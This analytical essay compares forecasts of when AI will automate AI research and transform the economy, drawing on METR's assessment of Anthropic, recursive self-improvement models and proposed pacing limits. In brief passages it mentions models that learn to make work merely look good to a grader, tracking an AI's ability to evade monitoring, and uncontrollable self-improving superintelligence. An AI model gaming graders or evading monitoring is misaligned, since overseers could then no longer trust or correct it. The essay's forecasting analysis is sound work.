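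This argument applies differently to the window's two limits. The slow spread of AI through the economy doesn't keep the window open, because the window is defined by what agents can do. TED-AI could arrive in 2028 while most firms went on employing people for years. Davidson expected a similar gap, in which the capabilities would take about three years and companies would take about ten to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to over 95%, if AI is aligned. But if agents can't do the work between tasks, they can't replace people across whole jobs, and the window stays open even when defined by capabilities. Narayanan's forecast therefore depends on how long AI remains unable to do that work. He accepts that agents may soon overcome their present weaknesses in creativity and judgment.

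### The forecasts side by side

The table shows how much time each forecast leaves, counting from December 2026. Where a forecast gives only a duration, the table shows when that period begins.

| Forecaster | Made in | Endpoint | Forecast | Implied length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | AI that could do all cognitive tasks | Even odds of under 3 years | 3 years from AI that could do 20% of tasks |
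| Update of Davidson's model | Early 2025 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 in the central scenario | 2 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | Transformation of the economy | Decades | Decades |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | 2035 or later | 9 years or more |
| Cotra | October 2025 | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Perhaps a year or less | Begins when AI has automated AI research |
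| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | 11 months |
| Halstead | August 2026 | AC | January 2029 | 25 months |
| Lifland | August 2026 | AC | January 2030 | 37 months |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Up to 13 months |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | About even odds of 13 months or less |

Differences in endpoints explain much of the spread, but not all of it. Karpathy's human-like employee and the AI Futures Project's TED-AI are fairly similar endpoints, yet Karpathy forecasts nine years and the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of about one. Karpathy's forecast is also more than a year older. Patel, who interviewed him, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of how people changed their forecasts in November.

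### How AI 2027 has fared

None of these endpoints has arrived, so nobody can yet score a forecast of the window itself. The evidence comes from forecasts of intermediate steps, and AI 2027 contains the most detailed ones.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. That was their most likely year when they published it, but their medians were later. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, said Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 and suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Readers should therefore have expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the story.

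In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable prediction with what happened. In February, they found that progress overall was at about 65% of the predicted pace when averaged over categories, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions. More data raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and by August the group put it at 70–90%, depending on the method.

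The average combines very different results. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 0.66x the pace of the published curve, which contained an error, and at 1.04x the pace of the corrected curve.

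The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. AI's speed-up of AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted figure. The forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue, which depends on real usefulness, had since overtaken the prediction. Both points are fair, but the speed-up fell short partly because the forecasters had started from too high a figure, having since lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was at the start of 2025. The rest of the shortfall reflects slower growth.

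By November, the group thought the speed-up had moved from far behind AI 2027 to five months ahead of it. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. A miss that large suggests a fault in the model as well as in its settings. This casts doubt on the February 2027 date, because the group got that date by keeping the few simulations that happened to match the new estimate and relying on the same model's predictions for what came next.

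The 1.7x figure could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3x and 3x. If AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, an overall speed-up of 2x implies a 1.7x contribution from AI, but one of 1.3x implies only about 1.2x.

### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

On January 14, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours, and at the trend since 2019 it would have reached a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median was higher, at 24 hours, because she thought progress might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

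By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low. METR already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the model could sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

So far, Cotra's correction looks too large. METR's figure in November was about 40 hours, and at the current pace the year would end at about 50. That would make her January median about one doubling too low and her March guess about one doubling too high, though the exact errors are uncertain because METR's old and new suites aren't strictly comparable. The March guess would be about as far off as the January one, even though she had two more months of data and had just joined METR. She is also a skilled forecaster who placed third of 413 people in a contest on AI developments.

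In March, Cotra also considered how much splitting up long projects could lower the horizon needed to end the window. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage other AIs through a much larger project. She doubted this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Even if it does, the AI needs a horizon of two months instead of six. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is 11 months away instead of 17.

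### Todd's scores

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts by several groups with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

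The size of the error depended on the measure:

- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.
- Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached it in April.
- Todd expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, in 2030. Models scored 94% in September 2026.
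- In a survey from December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The misses range from a few months to more than three years, or almost three decades if that solution holds up, and the largest are in math. Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's forecasts were also not all too slow. He expected an 80% horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026, which still looks right, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue may prove too high.

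In a pilot study, METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. The median answers were 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, even assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended month-long projects. These figures now look low because the estimated doubling at Anthropic happened before AI had passed any such test, though it doesn't refute the forecasts.

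### Should forecasters correct for having been too slow?

Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests that shortening a forecast because past forecasts were usually too long would often count the same evidence twice. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the old one. The faster trend lasted, and progress exceeded his forecasts on several measures at once. A forecaster who now uses a doubling time of 3.6 months has already corrected that mistake. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he made the same correction at the end of 2025.

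The AI Futures Project's revisions also suggest caution. Its median dates moved a long way within one year:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

The group seems to be following the latest evidence in both directions rather than always reacting late. Every change in the table makes the window shorter, which could mean that the group reacts too slowly, since a forecaster who expects to shorten a forecast next quarter should shorten it today. But just before these changes, in December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic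 about how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding. In November 2026, the group reversed that change after seeing evidence of this kind of speed-up.

Other forecasters also lengthened their estimates in 2025, and some of their reasons have held up. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. If the ratio for GPT-5 still holds, AI can now complete tasks of about seven hours with that reliability, and at the current pace it would reach month-long tasks in about April 2028.

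Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the November revisions went too far. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings about Anthropic, but those findings concern the automation of AI research, and people who expect a long window mostly doubt a later step, from SAR to TED-AI. An AI researcher might still need data from medicine, law or management that a laboratory can't easily produce. This is a good objection to the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, but a weak one to SAR arriving in 2027.

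Tadepalli also doubts that AI explains most of Anthropic's faster progress. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and doubling the growth rate of those chips could speed up overall progress by 1.24x without any help from AI. He thinks employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up are implausible too. By his calculation, if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3x.

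OpenAI's question is unusually close to the definition of AC, which also depends on what a company would give up to keep its AI. Forty percent is well short of everyone. But the researchers compared the latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the 1.3x excludes what GPT-5.2 already contributed. Their answer is good evidence against a sevenfold speed-up at OpenAI, but it doesn't show that AI's total contribution is small.

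Mowshowitz's forecast falls between those of Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project. He gives SAR a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and, barring a slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks much of November's revision was people catching up with evidence they should have used months earlier. A large change was reasonable for them, but a forecaster who was already using the faster trend had less to correct and should move the date earlier again only on evidence that the pace has increased since.

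## What would shorten the window?

A forecaster who already uses the 3.6-month doubling time needs a specific reason to expect faster progress. The best candidate is AI that speeds up AI research, because each gain can help produce the next.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from the inside from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for such work, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

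Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

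Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's newer unreleased models don't fit the argument that its scores jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and then rose at the old rate. The public models alone could support that argument. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

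METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and now they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and a third favored a non-AI cause that Anthropic redacted. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

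Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public version leaves out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up its rivals. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

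There are still reasons to take the finding seriously. METR kept control of its conclusions, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's own estimate was also close. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its private report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

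Even so, this report does not justify halving the 3.6-month doubling time. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which included a fairly slow stretch before late 2025. In the same year that Anthropic's pace doubled, the longest time horizon from any company kept doubling about every four months. The report matters to a forecast mainly because it suggests that AI already causes most of Anthropic's speedup. If so, better AI could increase the pace further.

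If the pace of progress doubled every year from now on, horizons would reach a work-year in 13 months instead of 20, and ten work-years in 18 months instead of 32.

### Davidson's three stages

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI provides more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of economic models to show that the strength of the whole loop is the product of the strengths of its stages. One weak stage can therefore stop progress from accelerating, however strong the other two are.

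The first stage looks strong. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing eight times as much code as they had before coding agents. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated what this would mean for research as a whole. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the standard formula gives an overall uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, and every model METR tried gave more than 2. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

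Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the uplift from the other direction, starting with METR's twofold speed-up:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She puts the figure at two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about AI's share.
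2. Software progress needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace through labor alone takes nine times as much labor, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labor each month. Cotra therefore guesses that the uplift today is about 10x.

A 10x uplift is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in the polls, but the figure depends heavily on METR's central estimate. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and software normally accounts for half of it, software has to improve 1.6 times as fast, which takes about 2.6 times as much labor. That smaller uplift is much more consistent with Tadepalli's doubts about a sevenfold speed-up of researchers.

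Davidson also considers the third stage a little stronger than before. Part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making gains easier to find, so the same effort produced more progress. A reader who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has reason to raise their estimate of this stage by more, since the speed-up must then have another cause.

### When would the loop sustain itself?

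With a fixed stock of chips and people, research gets faster only if the software gets better. But ideas get harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling of total research effort to date more than doubles the amount of research AI can do on the same chips.

Suppose a company's AI does all of its research, and the next doubling of cumulative research effort takes six months. The doubling after that requires twice as much new research. If software quality has risen by 1.2 doublings in the meantime, the AI works 2.3 times as fast, so the second doubling takes 13% less time than the first. If quality has risen by only 0.8 doublings, the AI works 1.7 times as fast, and the second doubling takes 15% longer.

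| Doubling of cumulative effort | Time if each yields 1.2 doublings of quality | Time if each yields 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| Fourth | 4.0 months | 9.1 months |
| Fifth | 3.4 months | 10.4 months |

After these five doublings, which take the first company 23 months, its software is 64 times as good as at the start. The second company takes 40 months, and its software is 16 times as good. The simple formula would give the first company infinitely good software by month 46, which is impossible, so some other limit must take over before then.

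Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that two returns of this kind have to exceed one. AI must get more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it must take over the remaining tasks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if AI only takes on more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

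Tadepalli estimated both returns from past progress. The return for taking over new tasks was 3.45, well above one, but the return for efficiency was 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling in the example above would take only 5% less time than the one before. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. The largest source of uncertainty by far was the past rate of efficiency improvement, existing estimates of which differ by a factor of ten.

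Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop sustains itself if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a 4x uplift in April 2026, when Claude's score had risen about 16 points since the launch of Claude Code. Even if the 4x is not exaggerated, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

That result is less reassuring than it looks. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. They see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the reports from Anthropic's staff don't show a further rise since April. Reported uplift went from 4x in April to 12x in October,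 while AECI was climbing at about 29 points a year, so each point added roughly 8%. Both the 9% and the 8% overstate the gain in research effort, because labor is only part of that effort.

Any uplift that stops growing speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI triples a company's research effort once and then gets no better at helping. Cumulative effort ends up three times as large as it would have been. If each doubling of effort doubles the software's quality, the software ends up 1.6 doublings ahead of the old trend and then improves at the old rate. Something similar happens if AI speeds up only some parts of the work. For example, if a company's code runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double the code's speed on that chip.

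The threshold for a self-sustaining loop matters much more to the time from SAR to TED-AI than to the arrival of SAR. It describes what happens after AI has taken over all or nearly all of the research, which is about when SAR arrives. Davidson updated strongly toward full automation coming soon but only moderately toward an explosion afterwards. So METR's findings bring SAR closer even if the loop never sustains itself.

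### Experiments need chips

The usual objection is that AI researchers can't test their ideas without computing power. If a company has the equivalent of a million researchers but can run only a thousand experiments at a time, most of them will be waiting. Experiments already use most of the computing power that companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024.

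The historical data are inconclusive about how far labor can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labor and computing power could substitute for each other in one of their two models but were strong complements in the other, meaning that more of one did little without more of the other.

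The table shows how much total research effort would grow under three assumptions if labor increased but computing power for experiments didn't. In the strict case, effort can't exceed whichever input is scarcer. In the partial case, effort is the harmonic mean of labor and compute, 2 ÷ (1/labor + 1/compute). In the weak case, it is the square root of their product, as in Cotra's calculation.

| Increase in labor | Strict bottleneck | Partial bottleneck | Weak bottleneck |
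|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.0x | 1.6x | 2.0x |
| 10x | 1.0x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 100x | 1.0x | 2.0x | 10x |

Davidson replies that a speed-up of about 2x from labor, with no faster growth in computing power, rules out the strict case but not a bottleneck that appears a little later, which he always found the most plausible kind. In the partial case, for example, ten times the labor already provides nine-tenths of the effort that unlimited labor would, so a company could see a real acceleration this year and almost none next year.

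The strength of the reply again depends on METR's estimate. If software is improving two to three times as fast as before, the speedup is hard to explain even in the partial case. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, four times as much labor can explain it in the partial case.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against a near-term bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR (2026) had reached a similar position in a July note about the economic models, where it listed several ways an acceleration could fizzle out and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them.

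The clearest sign of a growing loop would be Anthropic's pace continuing to rise through 2027 while its computing power grows at the old rate. If staff report larger and larger uplifts but the pace stays at two, a bottleneck has probably started to limit it.

### Better research taste

Better taste in choosing experiments would ease the shortage of them, because researchers would learn more from each one. If it halved the number of experiments needed for a useful result, a company would gain as much as it would from doubling its chips for experiments. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months.

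Anthropic has compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. *TasteVal* also found fast recent gains, though only in how much computing the models saved. These tests cover choices whose results are known fairly quickly. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, argues that the harder kind of research taste is difficult to train because there is no answer key for which hypotheses will prove promising, and even experienced people can't reliably pick the ideas that will change a field.

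Of the four remaining developments, faster improvement in taste would do the most to bring SAR closer, since taste is most of what separates SAR from AC. Using *TasteVal*'s faster rate of improvement in the AI Futures Model made the median date of superintelligence more than a year earlier. Taste that improved with every new model would keep progress moving faster, while a single step up would give only a one-time gain.

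A company could test whether AI chooses research programs as well as its best researchers do by giving each the same budget of chips, letting each choose a program, and comparing the results after six months. If the AI's programs regularly produced better results, the main argument for a long gap between the automated coder (AC) and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would no longer hold.

### Learning on the job

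A new employee is usually much more useful after six months because they have learned the code, the customers and which colleague to ask. Today's agents can keep notes, but what they learn on a job mostly doesn't change the underlying model. An agent that updated its own weights as it worked could gain the same kind of knowledge and, unlike an employee, pass it to every copy of itself.

There is little public evidence that anyone has this working. The nearest test is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into an unfamiliar game-like environment with no instructions or stated goal. Claude Opus 5 led with 30.2% when The Decoder reported on it in August, and it solved five tasks that no earlier model had solved. That is real progress at learning by trial and error within a single session, but it doesn't show that a model can retain what it learned for months.

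An agent's ability to become familiar with a project would matter most for whole jobs, and therefore for TED-AI. If familiarity accounts for a threefold gap between benchmarks and real work, an agent that acquired it would end the window about six months sooner at the current pace of progress.

Employers would probably be the first to notice, as an agent's success rate at their company rose month after month without a new model, on tasks where better notes and instructions had stopped helping. At first this would be a one-time gain as agents caught up with experienced staff. Progress would stay faster if developers could pool what millions of copies learned and train the next model on it, because more use would then produce more experience to train on. Companies that keep their data private would slow this down.

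### Training on work that is hard to check

Reliable feedback on work such as legal strategies and research plans would extend the rapid improvement in code and math to the work agents do worst. The feedback might come from another model that grades against written criteria, or from a way of predicting early what an expert would conclude a year later. A grader that rewards work for looking good would not be enough, because the model would learn to produce work that looks good whether or not it is.

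The most encouraging figure comes from Anthropic, where Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. But even when a coding task is vague, the person who set it can run the finished code, so this is not yet evidence about work with no test at all. METR's evaluation-design task is a better guide to such work, and the best model had only just reached the standard on that task by November.

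Without such a method, AI research could speed up while most other work did not, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. Better algorithms would help AI find still better ones, because a company can measure the result of each. The gains might hardly reach jobs whose results are disputed or take a long time to appear. SAR could then arrive long before TED-AI. SAR could itself be delayed if choosing research directions turned out to be hard to check.

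Success here would speed up long-term progress on hard-to-check work and leave the pace on checkable tasks about the same. If it stopped a tenfold gap between benchmarks and real work from doubling every year, horizons on real work would reach a work-year in 32 months instead of 46. The sign of success would be transfer between kinds of work, such as a model trained on graded legal arguments also starting to design evaluations that METR's staff want to use.

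### Another advance like reasoning models

Reasoning models offered a new way to turn computing power into capability. Around when they arrived, the doubling time of time horizons roughly halved. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but growth hasn't slowed so far.

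A second advance of this size might halve the doubling time again, to 1.8 months. If it stayed there for a year and then returned to 3.6 months, horizons would reach a work-year in 10 months instead of 20, and ten work-years in 20 months instead of 32. There has been about one such advance since METR's record began in 2019, which very loosely suggests a one-in-seven chance each year, or more if AI has made research much faster.

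A new method would show up as a steady rise in scores as developers increase some input they had barely used before, and rival companies would get similar gains within months. OpenAI published a chart of such a rise for thinking time when it released its first reasoning model. By contrast, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump with Claude Mythos Preview may have come from a bigger model than the trend in computing power would predict, in which case the pace of progress should fall back as computing power returns to its trend.

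The faster pace would probably last one to several years, for as long as companies could keep multiplying the new input, and then fade as that input came to dominate their budgets. But two years at that pace would be enough to push horizons past a work-year.

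## What would make it last longer?

The 3.6-month doubling time depends on inputs that developers have been increasing very quickly, and they may not be able to keep that up. Developers or governments could also slow progress on purpose.

### Chips, electricity and money

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further recently, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

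The total stock of chips still doubles about every seven months, because recent additions are large compared with the older stock. If additions keep doubling every nine months, the stock's doubling time will gradually lengthen to nine months. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, their doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 4.6. Even if that happened today, horizons would reach a work-year in 26 months instead of 20. The leading companies could delay the slowdown by buying a larger share of the world's chips.

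Money and electricity may become tighter limits later in the decade. A data center campus that draws five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, would cost roughly $200 billion. If a company triples its compute every year while chips provide 40% more computing per dollar each year, its spending has to slightly more than double annually. At that rate, spending of $100 billion in 2027 would grow to about $1 trillion in 2030.

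In Whitfill and colleagues' compute model, slower compute growth delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. The delay grows to seven years if they require 80% reliability, because that milestone is further away and more of the progress towards it has to happen after compute growth slows. In another version, where extra training compute gradually becomes less useful, the delay for a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

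Models have already reached a one-week horizon, so those dates are too late, but the same method gives a useful estimate of the delay from today. If compute growth halves at the start of 2028, about when growth begins to slow in OpenAI's projections, horizons reach a work-year in 28 months instead of 20 and ten work-years in 52 months instead of 32.

Whitfill and colleagues also ran the model with human researchers included, assuming that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth slowed horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, which would make these delays only slightly shorter. AI research labor could shorten them more.

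Developers may also have more room to scale than outsiders thought. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to the Chinese-language report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models may still have used more, and guessed that Anthropic's next big training run would take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

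Companies are also getting more out of each chip. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning (RL) benefits from this because much of its computation goes to running the model on practice problems.

### Have the gains from reinforcement learning faded?

The fast trend since 2024 may be a temporary burst caused by giving RL a much larger share of training compute. If so, the doubling time should return to about seven months once that share can't grow much further.

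Even a temporary speedup would make every later milestone arrive sooner. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would end up about eleven times as long as if they had doubled every seven months. That equals two extra years of progress at the old pace, and the gain would remain after the speedup ended.

Some forecasters expected the slowdown to begin in 2026, but time horizons show no sign of it. At the old pace, the longest horizon would have reached about 16 hours by November 2026, not 40.

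This isn't a clean test of the argument, because pretraining improved in the same year. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's loss figures as confirmation that pretraining still had room to improve, and Mowshowitz dated the renewed gains to GPT-5.3. The pretraining gains may have hidden a slowdown in the gains from RL, which could have begun roughly on schedule.

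The argument is therefore weaker than it was a year ago but still plausible. It would gain support if horizon growth slowed in 2027 as OpenAI's pretraining gains ran out. In the earlier scenario where the burst ends in six months, the slowdown adds 14 months to the time until horizons reach a work-year.

### Companies slowing themselves down

Anthropic is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A race this close limits how much one company can lengthen the window, because a rival can reach the endpoint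 first if Anthropic waits alone.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers didn't wait long for a successor.

Delaying a release also slows AI research less than delaying training does, because a company can keep using an unreleased model internally. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that the one from November scored well above Fable 5.2. The window could therefore end inside a company before the public sees a model capable of ending it.

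### The proposed common limits

The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic both want measures that would let developers slow down together. OpenAI's Pachocki proposed limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. In the same passage, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

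Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but thought loss alone would make a poor limit, partly because it doesn't capture what RL adds. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese-language report, he noted that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on capability, 137 to 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. He also worried that companies could make their loss look worse without weakening their models, or put more effort into RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Besides loss, he would track capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

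Davidmanheim raised a more basic problem, that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one company's tokenizer produces 140 tokens and the other's produces 180, their losses per token are 0.71 and 0.56. Only the second model appears to have fallen below a limit of 0.70. Testing both on the same text and dividing each total loss by the number of characters would solve this particular problem.

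Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) supported a limit on loss in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but thought today's base models might already be good enough for further training to produce SAR, in which case the limit might barely delay SAR.

They also warned that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. When it ended, companies could use all those discoveries at once and return to something close to the old trend. For example, a cap on capability from month 6 to month 12 might hardly delay a horizon of one work-year, which the trend reaches in month 20. The cap would still provide more time before horizons passed the capped level, which could be valuable for safety work.

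*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In its example, a company starts by using 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% leaves less than a quarter as much, which undoes 15 to 19 months of growth if compute doubles every seven to nine months. A delay of about a year is therefore plausible, provided all the leading companies comply and auditors can verify that they do.

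### Laws and governments

Existing state laws do little to slow AI directly. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), but developers can do both without slowing down. Courts could impose a more drastic measure. Public Citizen and other nonprofits are suing five developers to block further work on the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026).

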